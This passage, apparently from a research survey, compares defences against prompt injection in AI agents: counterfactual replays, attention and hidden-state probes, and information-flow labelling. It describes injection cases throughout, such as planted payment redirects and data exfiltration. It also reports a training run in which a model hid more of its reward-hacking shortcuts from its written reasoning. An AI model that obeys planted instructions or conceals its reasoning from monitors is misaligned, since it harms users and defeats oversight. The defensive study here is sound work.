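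Most commercial providers don't release the probabilities needed to compute the score, so a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, calculates them. It saves time by processing the full context and all the shortened versions in one batch. Kim and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that scores of this kind agree closely between small and large models. When they tried various stand-ins for an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro, models with more than 12 billion parameters caught nearly all the attacks. But the score measures what would drive Gemma's choice, so it can point to the wrong cause if the agent's own model responds differently to a passage.

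When CausalArmor flags a passage, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts. CausalArmor then replaces all the reasoning the agent wrote after that passage with a placeholder, and the agent chooses an action again. CausalArmor doesn't score this new action before running it.

One test run shows why the agent's written reasoning has to be masked. A user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice about a rent increase. An attacker had added a demand for a bank transfer, supposedly needed to unlock the full document. Cleaning removed the demand from the notice, but the agent had already accepted it in its written reasoning and sent the money. With the reasoning masked, the agent returned to the rent increase and looked up the scheduled payment. Across all the tests, the attack success rate was 0.29% with masking and 1.75% without it.

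### What the exponential bound is worth

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds at any point in a task of $T$ steps. The proof makes two assumptions about the context after cleaning:

- If someone took the cleaned passages out completely, the model would prefer the action the user wants to every malicious action, by at least $\beta$ in log-probability.
- Putting the cleaned passages back favours the user's action over every malicious one by at least a further $\gamma$.

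The two margins add up, so each malicious action has a probability of at most $e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. Adding this up over all the malicious actions, $\mathcal{Y}_{mal}$, and all the steps gives

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \leq T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{mal}| \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

With invented values of ten steps, five malicious actions and $\beta + \gamma = 10$, the bound is about 0.002. If the cleaning works badly and the sum drops to 3, the bound is about 2.5, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

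Both margins have to hold at every step, but CausalArmor measures neither while the agent runs. As evidence for $\beta$, Kim and colleagues cite the models' good performance on legitimate tasks. For $\gamma$, they show that cleaning sharply lowers the scores of planted passages in AgentDojo. Neither finding guarantees a minimum margin on untested text. Detection errors also undermine the bound, because a planted passage that CausalArmor misses stays in the context uncleaned, and $\beta$ has to hold while the agent can still read it.

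Another problem is that Kim and colleagues define $|\mathcal{Y}_{mal}|$ as the number of malicious tools. The attack that pays Mallory uses the same tool as the payment to Alice and changes only the recipient, so this count leaves it out. The bound explains why good detection and good cleaning together could make attacks very rare, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

In experiments on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, no more than 0.62% of attacks succeeded against CausalArmor for any combination of model and attack style. Legitimate tasks took 22–30% longer than with no defence, whereas MELON more than doubled the time for the two models on which Kim and colleagues ran it. CausalArmor slightly raised utility without an attack for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 89% to 82% for Claude and from 93% to 87% for Gemini 3 Pro. It also cut attack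 success against Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4% on DoomArena, a test in which an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product catalogue in response.

### Rewriting the observations

AttriGuard, built by He and colleagues, keeps both the request and the outside text, but rewrites the outside text so that it is less able to steer the agent. This approximates the imagined context in the definition of control effect, where observations supply facts but cannot steer. AttriGuard treats a call as suspicious if it disappears in the second run, whereas MELON treats a call as suspicious if it stays the same.

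At each step, AttriGuard holds back the proposed tool calls and gives the same model a second context, which contains the user's task, the agent's real past actions and rewritten versions of the observations. It then compares the calls the model proposes in this replay with the original ones.

The replay keeps past actions fixed because harmless differences would otherwise build up. One run might open the calendar first and the other the inbox, and after a few steps the calls would no longer correspond. When the real actions are copied into the replay, a difference at the current step comes mostly from the rewriting. However, AttriGuard also copies in any earlier action an attacker has already influenced, along with reasoning of the kind that CausalArmor masks. A later section covers the other methods needed for influence that enters an agent's stored memory and acts in a later task.

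A language model does the rewriting with three operators:

- **Flattening** turns code-like structures into sentences. A data record with an amount and a recipient becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X."
- **Perspective rewriting** turns direct address into description. A sentence telling the reader to send a report becomes a remark that, according to the text, someone should send it.
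- **Causal weakening** removes reasons that make an action seem necessary. A statement that the task requires a payment becomes a statement that the text claims the payment is relevant.

He and colleagues used the first two operators in their main experiments. With flattening alone, 12.17% of attacks in one strong style still succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini. Adding perspective rewriting brought this to zero.

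The instructions for perspective rewriting require the rewriting model to change the grammar and to delete any content presented as a message from someone to the AI assistant. The two strongest attack styles in the tests open with text presented as an important message from the user to the model. He and colleagues did not test the deletion rule separately, so part of AttriGuard's success may come from recognising suspicious text, the approach they set out to replace.

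To decide whether a proposed call survives the replay, AttriGuard applies three steps:

1. If the replay contains no call to the same function, AttriGuard blocks the proposed call.
2. If the replay contains a call to the same function with the same arguments, apart from formatting, the proposed call goes ahead.
3. If the function matches but the arguments differ, a language model sees the user's task, the proposed call and the calls from the replay. It decides whether the proposed call still fits the task.

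The third step is there because two unmanipulated runs often word a summary or an email differently. When He and colleagues required an exact match instead, utility without an attack fell from 70.6% to 64.7%.

The transfer to Alice should pass at the second step, since her account number is a fact that the rewriting should leave unchanged. If planted text changes the recipient to Mallory and the rewriting neutralizes that text, the replay will still pay Alice. The recipients then differ, and the language model at the third step should reject the payment to Mallory. But if the rewritten text still leads the replay to pay Mallory, the two runs agree and Mallory receives the money.

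When AttriGuard blocks a call, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and continues the task. It still works from the original observations, because rewriting can lose details that tools need. When He and colleagues ran the agent on the rewritten text alone, utility without an attack dropped from 70.6% to 61.8%.

### AttriGuard's results and exclusions

He et al. tested AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDojo, they report a 0% success rate for four fixed attacks, which are templates written in advance without knowledge of the defence. A later section covers their tests with adaptive attacks. Without an attack, utility fell by about 3% overall, but Llama lost roughly 20% on travel tasks. These tasks can need as many as 18 tool calls, and the replay can differ by accident at each one.

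AttriGuard uses about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent. For Llama, average input per task rose from about 22,800 tokens to 45,400. For Gemini it rose only from 11,900 to 12,800, because the undefended agent also used tokens on the attackers' tasks. These counts leave out the extra model that does the rewriting and judging. Time per task, which includes that model's work, roughly tripled to 32 seconds for Gemini and 41 for Llama.

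Results were much weaker on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. In a sample of 400 cases, average attack success with AttriGuard ranged from 17% for Gemini to 52% for Qwen, and for Llama it fell only from 44% to 38%. According to He and colleagues, this is because the benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user's own instruction asks for it and AttriGuard is supposed to allow it. The explanation is plausible, but they don't report how many such cases there were, so it is unclear how many of the remaining successes were real failures of the defense.

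AttriGuard's 0% figure on AgentDojo also depends on the exclusions described in the previous section, so it doesn't show that AttriGuard can handle text-only attacks or tasks that leave a decision entirely to outside content. MELON had trouble with both. Most of the misses that Zhu and colleagues examined were text-only attacks, and its false alarms occurred when users told the agent to follow outside instructions.

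### Changing the request and the text together

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of change. The system can replay a decision in four versions, with the user's request either shown or hidden and the tool results either original or cleaned. When it hides the request, it replaces it with a question about whether the visible content tries to direct the agent, and has the model copy out the words that do. It then deletes those words from the tool results and checks whether the agent still makes the pending call when given the real request. The main rule flags the call if deleting the words stops the agent from making it and, with the request hidden, also stops the agent from taking the action those words called for. Another rule checks for a gradual shift over three successive steps.

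In one test, the user wanted a lunch event in the calendar, and an existing calendar entry contained an order to read and forward the user's unread email. When the text was cleaned, the agent still chose its first two pending calls, to look up a contact and create the event, but not the third, to read the unread email. AgentSentry blocked that third call, and the agent finished the task using the cleaned text.

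Continuing in this way lets the agent complete many more tasks. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks with Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry stopped every attack and the agent completed 92% of tasks. A version that ended the run at the first alarm also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 55%. The method depends heavily on finding the right words to delete. When Zhang and colleagues weakened the question used to find those words, attack success rose to about 20%, close to the level with no cleaning.

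MELON and CausalArmor remove a whole request or a whole passage, so they can raise an alarm without first marking which words are instructions. But a passage may also hold facts the agent needs, and removing it takes those away too. AttriGuard and AgentSentry try to remove only the instructions, which comes closer to the definition of improper influence. However, they need a language model to find or weaken the instructions, and an attacker can try to disguise them.

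Another option is to keep the text the same and change only its source. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) switches the source of a statement between trusted and untrusted while holding the task, the statement, its position and the policy fixed. Across 450 prepared tasks, the switch changed the action in 5.4% of cases with competing evidence and 1.7% of those with supporting evidence. The models therefore usually acted the same way regardless of the source, but the percentages alone don't show whether they followed the statement both times or ignored it both times.

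### How well the results hold up

Each team reports very low attack success for its own method. Zhang and colleagues reran MELON, CausalArmor and AttriGuard alongside AgentSentry on a version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases, using GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Each range below runs from the best model's result to the worst model's, averaged over attack styles. The last column is the share of legitimate tasks in which the defence intervened with no attack present.

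| Method | Attack success, developers' own tests | Attack success, AgentSentry team's tests | Needless interventions, AgentSentry team's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0.2–1.3% | 1.0–1.9% | 14–24% |
| CausalArmor | 0.1–0.5% | 12–13% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 1.5–7.3% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 0% | 2–5% |

These figures come from a rival team that used different models and attacks from the original tests. The CausalArmor result needs particular care because Ahad and colleagues found no released code for the part they studied and reconstructed the score from the paper, so their version may not behave like Google's. An intervention also disrupts the task less in CausalArmor, which cleans a passage and lets the agent continue. With GPT-4o, it intervened on 58% of legitimate tasks, but utility fell only from 78% to 71%.

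The same defence on the same model can give very different results. Zhu and colleagues and He and colleagues both tested MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with the attack that poses as an important message, and they measured attack success rates of 0.79% and 15.19% respectively. Without MELON, the rates were also different, at 6.20% and 22.11%, so the test setup accounts for at least part of the gap.

In all the tests, counterfactual checks stopped most fixed attacks. In the AgentSentry team's tests, average attack success without a defence was between 26% and 39%, and even CausalArmor cut it by more than half. The results differ on how many attacks still succeed and how much the checks disrupt legitimate work. All the tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even zero successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%, and that limit applies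 only to attacks like the ones they tried.

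## View two: look for the influence inside the model or in its written reasoning

A counterfactual test requires at least one more run of the model. The first run already leaves evidence in the numbers the model computes before a tool call and in the reasoning that many models write before they act. The argument for using this evidence is that the computation behind a hijacked call should differ from the computation behind an ordinary one, even when the two calls look identical in a log. Reading that computation also adds little work, because the model has to do it anyway.

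### Tracing a tool call through attention

For each token it writes, a language model uses a step called attention to weight the earlier tokens and draw information from them. Each layer of the model has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel, each with its own set of weights.

Wang and colleagues, who defined Decision-level Security, built their system MindGuard on a pattern in these weights. In an ordinary call, attention falls mostly on the user's request and on the description of the tool the agent is calling. When a poisoned description has hijacked the call, attention falls heavily on the description of a tool the agent is not calling, and little falls on the user's request.

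MindGuard represents this as a dependence graph that links the possible sources of influence (the user's request, each tool's description and the result of each earlier call) to two parts of the new call, the choice of function and the arguments. Wang and colleagues treat these two parts separately because copying a value such as an email address into an argument produces strong, concentrated attention, which would hide the fainter signal from whatever influenced the choice of function.

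The raw weights are noisy. Some tokens attract heavy attention whatever they mean, and researchers call them attention sinks. To find them, MindGuard first merges the weights from all layers into one table, in which the middle layers count most. It takes the 80 context tokens that receive the most attention in total and measures how evenly that attention is spread over the output. If $P_j$ is the share of a token's attention that comes from output token $j$, and there are $N$ output tokens, the measure is

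$$H = \frac{-\sum_{j} P_j \log P_j}{\log N}$$

A value near 1 means all the output tokens attend to this token about equally, as they would to an attention sink. A word that matters to the call tends to draw attention from only a few output tokens. MindGuard discards candidates above a cutoff, set at 0.85 in the tests. Without this filter, its average precision on one model fell by 36%.

The strength of each link in the graph, $w$, is the sum of the squared attention weights between a source and a part of the call. Squaring stops many tiny weights from adding up to a large one. A hundred tokens with a weight of 0.005 each add up to 0.5, the same as one token with a weight of 0.5, but after squaring, the single token adds 100 times as much to $w$ as the hundred tokens combined.

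Finally, for each tool $s$ that the agent is not calling, and each part $t$ of the call, MindGuard computes an anomaly ratio:

$$\alpha_{s,t} = \frac{w(s,t)}{w(u,t) + w(c,t)}$$

Here $u$ is the user's request and $c$ is the description of the tool the agent is calling. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the link is 0.5 for the request and 0.4 for the called tool. An unused tool with a link of 0.05 then has a ratio of about 0.06. If a poisoned description has a link of 0.6 and the other two links are 0.2 and 0.3, its ratio is 1.2. MindGuard raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold, and identifies the tool responsible. Because the measure is relative, one threshold can work for sets of tools whose descriptions differ greatly in length and style.

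### What MindGuard's results measure

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five small open models with a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. Average precision, which measures the share of alarms that are real attacks, summarised across all alarm thresholds, was between 94% and 99%. MindGuard traced 95% to 100% of the attacks it detected to the right tool. Each check took under a second and used no extra tokens.

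The harmless cases behind the 94–99% figure came from contexts with no poisoned description. Wang and colleagues also ran a harder comparison, using harmless cases in which a poisoned description was present but the model ignored it. Average precision ranged from 82% to 98%. With Qwen3-8B and a low threshold of 0.3, MindGuard caught every hijacked call, but it also flagged 39% of the calls in which the model had ignored the poison, compared with 7.5% of calls in clean contexts. At a threshold of 0.9, it caught 91% of the hijacked calls and flagged under 1% of the ignored ones. These rates are rough because this model had only 68 hijacked calls.

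The jump from 7.5% to 39% fits the view that attention correlates with influence but doesn't prove it. A poisoned description can draw attention without changing the call, perhaps because a model has to process an instruction before it can disregard it. Wang and colleagues accept that attention is "not strictly causal", and cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated a single attention head without affecting the model's output. They argue that totals over many heads and layers are more stable, but call this a heuristic. They also offer a proof that any call passing the check satisfies their policy-based definition, but the proof covers only influence as measured by attention. To establish that a description caused a call, someone would still have to remove the description and run the decision again.

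MindGuard also needs access to the model's internals, so Wang and colleagues see its main users as model providers and organisations that host open models themselves.

The anomaly ratio has a narrower scope than the graph because it scores only the descriptions of tools the agent is not calling. It would not score the text naming Mallory, which arrives in a lookup result. It could also flag a legitimate description, such as a refund tool's description with an instruction to look up the customer's number first, because that instruction should influence the lookup call.

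Attention Tracker, a 2025 detector, targets injected instructions more generally. It monitors particular attention heads whose focus shifts to an injected instruction. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it did worse than MindGuard against poisoned descriptions, a kind of attack it was not designed for.

### Comparing internal states before and after reading

Attention weights show where a model draws information from. A hidden state is the list of numbers in which the model represents a token and its surroundings at a given layer, and it may also reflect what the model has made of that information. TaskTracker, an early system from 2024, compared hidden states before and after a model read outside text. With $T_u$ for the user's task, $D$ for the document and $h$ for the hidden state, it worked from the difference

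$$\Delta = h(T_u, D) - h(T_u)$$

The two sides of the comparison differ only in the document, so any difference in the results must come from it. A classifier trained on these differences checks for signs that the document has diverted the model from its task.

Later detectors, among them InstructDetector and PIShield in 2025, classify the internal states directly. Most of this work dealt with single exchanges with a chatbot. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, extended it to agents that take many steps, and to much larger models. They used a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

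$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state just before the agent begins its reply, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned from examples, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The probe was used to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injected attack.

Dong and colleagues trained probes on eight combinations of AgentDojo setting, attack style and system instructions, then tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen moment with an injection a higher score than a randomly chosen moment without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Across eight open models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to Kimi-K3's 2.8 trillion, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979. These scores are slightly inflated because each model's score comes from the layer that did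 best on the test data. But a probe trained on Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks without retraining.

### Exposure is not influence

Dong and colleagues call what their probes detect "exposure". They deliberately label a moment positive if the agent has just read an injection, whether or not it goes on to obey, so a positive result doesn't show that the injection influenced the agent. For example, an agent that reads an injected order to pay Mallory but ignores it and pays Alice still counts as exposed.

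The researchers fed records of other models' runs through Qwen3-8B and applied its probe, which did about as well as the probes built for the models that had produced the runs. A small open model could therefore monitor a commercial agent whose internals are closed. But the probe's signal largely reflects what the text contains. Qwen3-8B had made none of the decisions in those records, so its hidden states could not show what had driven them.

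Probes trained to detect injections also pick up signals from the rest of the conversation. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built a baseline that uses no data from inside the model, only seven numbers such as the step the agent has reached and the length of the latest tool result. In the usual test, this baseline scored between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the probes themselves. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool result longer, so a classifier can score well by learning when attacks tend to come.

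To remove this shortcut, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same point in the same task without the injection. In other versions, they replaced the attack with a harmless notice in identical formatting or with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then trained new probes on examples that included clean twins and harmless notices. The table gives the median share of cases flagged across six open models, in applications the probes had seen in training.

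| What the agent has just read | Standard probe | Probe with matched training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's request in plain text | 98% | 96% |
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

Only the first row should raise an alarm. Part of the improvement comes from a slightly different way of fitting the classifier, which lowered alarms on clean twins from 80% to 59%. The rest comes from the new training examples. In applications that were not in the training data, the new probes still raised few false alarms, but at the same threshold they flagged only 58% of the plain-text attacks, against 95% for the standard probe.

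Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple word-counting classifier on the text of the latest tool result, using the same matched examples. It distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did. The probe was better at catching attacks in plain text, and its threshold carried over better to new applications, where it caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 38% for the word-counting classifier. For detecting that an injection is present, the hidden states therefore have a practical advantage over the text, but there is little sign that they hold evidence the text lacks.

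For four of the six models, the attacks that the new probe missed in unfamiliar applications were mostly ones the agent had ignored, so the probe's score may partly reflect how strongly the injected text influenced the agent. Ye and colleagues, whose 2026 work on role confusion both papers cite, found that models internally represent injected text as the role it imitates. A planted message that poses as the user's is therefore represented more like something the user wrote, which would help explain why labels on tool results fail to protect the agent.

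To investigate what their probes had detected, Dong and colleagues inserted each of 128 statements at the start of the model's reasoning, asked the model whether it was true, and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. They swapped the order of the answers to cancel any preference for the first option. A statement scored highly if the model's answer probabilities rose and fell with the probe's output and also predicted exposure on their own.

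For Qwen3-8B, the best match was a statement that a tool result contained a directive about how to respond. For Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the best matches concerned the risk that injected instructions were affecting the model's own next action. Those three models were also the hardest to attack, with an average attack success rate of 1.6%, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Three models are too few to support a conclusion, and they also differ from the rest in size and training. A signal about the agent's own plan is closer to what an influence check needs than a signal about the text of a tool result, so a probe trained to find it would be worth testing. One group has trained probes to separate hijacked from unhijacked agents, though Dong and colleagues note that its dataset was fairly small.

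### Probes as a first filter

AI companies already use probes to screen for injections, a task that does not require the probes to identify what caused an agent's decision. Kale and Vishwanath, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. In a typical layered design, a fast filter screens every tool result and sends suspicious ones to a slower check, such as a second language model that reads the conversation.

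Each false alarm then takes time to check. Kale and Vishwanath calculated how much checking would be needed if 1% of tool results carried an attack. For every million results, the standard probe at its default threshold would send 315,000 to the second check, of which at most 10,000 could be attacks. The probe with matched training would send 74,000. At one second per check, that would take about 21 hours instead of 88. The difference is much smaller with a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal results in the training applications. At that threshold, in familiar applications, the probe with matched training caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the standard probe caught 79%, with a similar number of second checks.

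Dong and colleagues used their probe to trigger a defence. When its score passes 0.5, their software starts the agent's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. Adding the passage at every turn stopped about as many attacks, but Qwen3-8B then completed only 54% of legitimate tasks, compared with 69% when the probe triggered the passage.

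A false alarm here only prompts the agent to think about injection before it acts, which does much less harm than blocking a payment. The probe detects exposure to an injection rather than its influence. That limitation hardly matters for this purpose, but it matters a great deal to an investigator who wants to know whether the attacker caused a payment that has already gone through.

### Written reasoning as evidence

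Written reasoning is the easiest evidence to read because it is in ordinary language. An agent about to pay Mallory may write that the bank's records give new payment details and that it should follow them, so an investigator knows where to look. It is harder to know what to conclude when the reasoning doesn't mention such details.

An agent's written reasoning does affect its actions. The passage that Dong and colleagues insert changes the outcome of attacks, and CausalArmor let more attacks through when it left the agent's earlier reasoning unmasked. But reasoning can drive an action without accurately showing where the idea came from. Once an agent has accepted a planted demand and restated it as a step in the task, the demand reads like the agent's own conclusion. A compromised model can also choose an action and then write a respectable justification for it.

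Dong and colleagues examined the reasoning at 634 moments when their probe had detected an injection, and found two main kinds of failure. In one, the agent never mentioned the risk in its reasoning. In the other, the agent recognised the risk but ignored it when it acted. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would miss the first kind, and might wrongly clear the agent in the second because the reasoning contains a sensible warning.

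When the reasoning did contain an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time. But even against the five more vulnerable models, the average attack success rate was 13.6%, so about 86% of attacks failed overall. Good defensive reasoning is therefore reassuring, but less so than the 92.9% figure alone suggests.

Few measurements show directly how often a model's written reasoning discloses what drove a result. A recent one concerns reward hacking, not injection. In reward hacking, a model takes a shortcut that scores well in training without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurement from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which analyzes one training run where the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning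 them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Over the same period, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop. The experiment was small and was not part of any production model.

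The percentages do not apply to injection. A model that takes a shortcut learned to do so in training, whereas a hijacked agent is responding to text it has just read, and the Google run did not measure how often such an agent names that text as its source. The finding that training can change how much the reasoning discloses does still apply, so a rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor. Even at the start of the run, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned.

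Models also differ in how much they can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. In principle, a model with such control could leave the source of an instruction out of its reasoning if the planted text included an instruction to do so.

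Some of a model's reasoning may never be written down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report from September, describes a technique called "recurrent depth" that OpenAI planned to use in its Astra model. The technique lets the model do some of its work outside the usual sequence of written steps. An investigator could not read that work as text, but a company with access to the model's hidden states could still try to probe it.

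## View three: limit in advance how much untrusted text can influence the agent

Some researchers use counterfactual tests and probes to look for the effect of an attacker's text after an agent has read it. Others try to limit that effect in advance, either by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions or by letting only a fixed amount of information from it reach that model. With that limit in place, nobody has to work out how strongly a particular email influenced a particular payment.

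### Why the limit has to come first

*Trident* (November 2026), a paper about a system of the same name, makes the case with an email from a caterer. A user tells an agent that Jane, the user's manager, has forwarded the email, which is about last week's team event and contains an invoice and a few requests. The user asks the agent to do what the email asks, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. An attacker has added two lines to the email. One gives new bank details for the payment, and the other asks the agent to send the list of attendees, with their dietary and access needs, to an outside address.

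An ordinary agent reads the whole email before it plans, and both lines look like things a caterer might write, so it may pay the attacker and send out private details about the user's colleagues. *Trident* attributes this failure to the reading itself, because once the model that picks the next action has seen the attacker's text, nothing outside that model can establish how much of the plan came from that text.

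That claim is too strong if it means no evidence is possible, since rerunning the decision provides some. But a rerun tests only the changes someone thought to try. To guarantee that an email could not have added a second payment, a developer has to control what reaches the planning model.

The timing of the control matters too. Dongol, who defined relative integrity, analysed simplified agents that lock their tools at different moments. An agent that locked them before its first untrusted read passed. Agents that read an email first failed, because an injection could act before the tools were locked. The drawback of locking early is that an agent without its payment tool can't pay legitimate bills.

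### CaMeL: finish the plan before reading

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. One plans and holds the tools but never sees untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools, so an attacker who takes it over cannot act through it directly. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and eight others published in 2025, builds on this idea by turning the plan into a computer program:

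1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program that calls the tools.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step needs something from an email or a web page, the second model reads the text and returns the value.
3. Each value carries a label that records where it came from, and the label follows the value through the program. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

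*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using CaMeL in companies, compares it with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the data in that message came from. But the paper criticizes CaMeL's programming language, a restricted form of Python, because some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. It recommends a smaller language designed for security.

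In the payment to Alice, the program would look up her account number and make one transfer. Text in the lookup result can't add a second transfer or delete a file, because the program has no step for either. It could still lead the second model to return Mallory's number, but that number would be labeled untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the transfer. But the policy would also block Alice's real number if it came from the same lookup, as with Decision-level Security.

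He and colleagues tested CaMeL on the reduced version of AgentDojo they used for AttriGuard. None of the four fixed attacks succeeded, but with no attack, utility fell from 58% to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 60% to 37% for Llama 3.3 70B. They report that CaMeL uses about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent, though their detailed figures range from about four times the input tokens for Llama to nearly 11 times for Gemini. The average Gemini task took 165 seconds with CaMeL, compared with 11 seconds without it.

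The loss of utility occurs mostly when nobody is attacking the agent. Under attack, Gemini completed about 43% of its tasks both with CaMeL and with no defence, because the attacks made the undefended agent fail many tasks it would otherwise have completed.

He and colleagues also tested IPIGuard, which makes the agent plan before reading but lets it use any read-only tool along the way. Gemini completed 74% of its tasks with IPIGuard, more than with no defence, partly because a fixed order of steps kept it from pausing to ask the user for the time. But 3.4% of attacks succeeded.

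CaMeL can do little with the caterer's email. Its planning model finishes the program before the agent opens the email, so the program can't include steps for requests that appear only there.

### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that lets the agent keep planning as it works. It labels every piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If the agent derives something new, $z$, from $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ combines theirs:

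$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

A result is therefore untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. A second set of labels records who may read each item. Before a tool call runs, ordinary software checks the labels. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context, and private information may go only to people allowed to read it.

FIDES stores untrusted text in variables and shows the planning model only their names, which keeps the model's context trusted. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the latest three emails to a colleague. The planning model can call the messaging tool with the variable's name as the message, and the software fills in the text. If the user wants a summary, an isolated model without tools writes it and puts it in another variable. An injected instruction in an email could still spoil the summary, for instance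 by making the isolated model leave it empty, but it cannot change the recipient.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from untrusted text. If a user asks the agent to create a calendar event when an email requests a meeting, the planning model has to know whether an email contains such a request. In FIDES, the isolated model can answer this with yes or no. The answer comes from an untrusted email but carries only one bit, so a policy may allow it to influence the calendar. The policy would block a free-text answer, which could carry a whole injected instruction.

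The formal guarantee is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove that their labels can enforce "explicit secrecy", which covers information an agent passes along directly. An outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Preventing this would require forbidding almost any outwardly visible action after the agent has read something secret, which they considered too restrictive.

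### Label creep

The planning model can also open a variable and read the text. Its context then becomes untrusted, and so do all its later decisions. *Trident* describes this as a case of label creep, a long-standing problem in systems that track information as a program runs, where labels only become more restrictive until the program can no longer do anything useful.

This problem is worse for agents than for ordinary programs. When a program takes a branch because of untrusted data, the branch eventually ends, and later steps need not depend on it. An agent makes a new decision after every observation, with everything it has read still in its context, so untrusted text can influence every later decision. If the agent opens the caterer's email, the payment, the reply and the message to Jane all inherit the untrusted label, and the task stalls.

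The effect can be large. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent that had label checks added but still read every tool result directly. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that each completed with GPT-4o and no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
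| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Travel is an exception because many of its tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. The ordinary agent's performance therefore didn't drop there, while FIDES's did because GPT-4o handled variables badly. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

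The checks stopped every real attack, whereas 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. FIDES was supposed to block many of the tasks it failed. In several banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file makes any later payment untrusted. In one Slack task, the agent made its context untrusted by listing the channels, although the user had already named the one it needed. These tests did not use the restricted yes-or-no answers, which Costa and colleagues found unnecessary for most of AgentDojo.

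*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons understate the benefit of labels. Commercial agents often ask a person to approve every action with consequences, while a labelled agent needs to ask only when the labels aren't enough to decide whether an action is allowed. The paper's system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that the model can avoid opening variables needlessly. It also lets the model ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which makes the text trusted.

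In the paper's example, an email holds a to-do list with ten items. Approving each action separately takes ten requests, but endorsing the email takes one. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced requests by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks without human help. Endorsement makes a single decision riskier, though, because a user who misses an eleventh item added by an attacker approves it along with the other ten.

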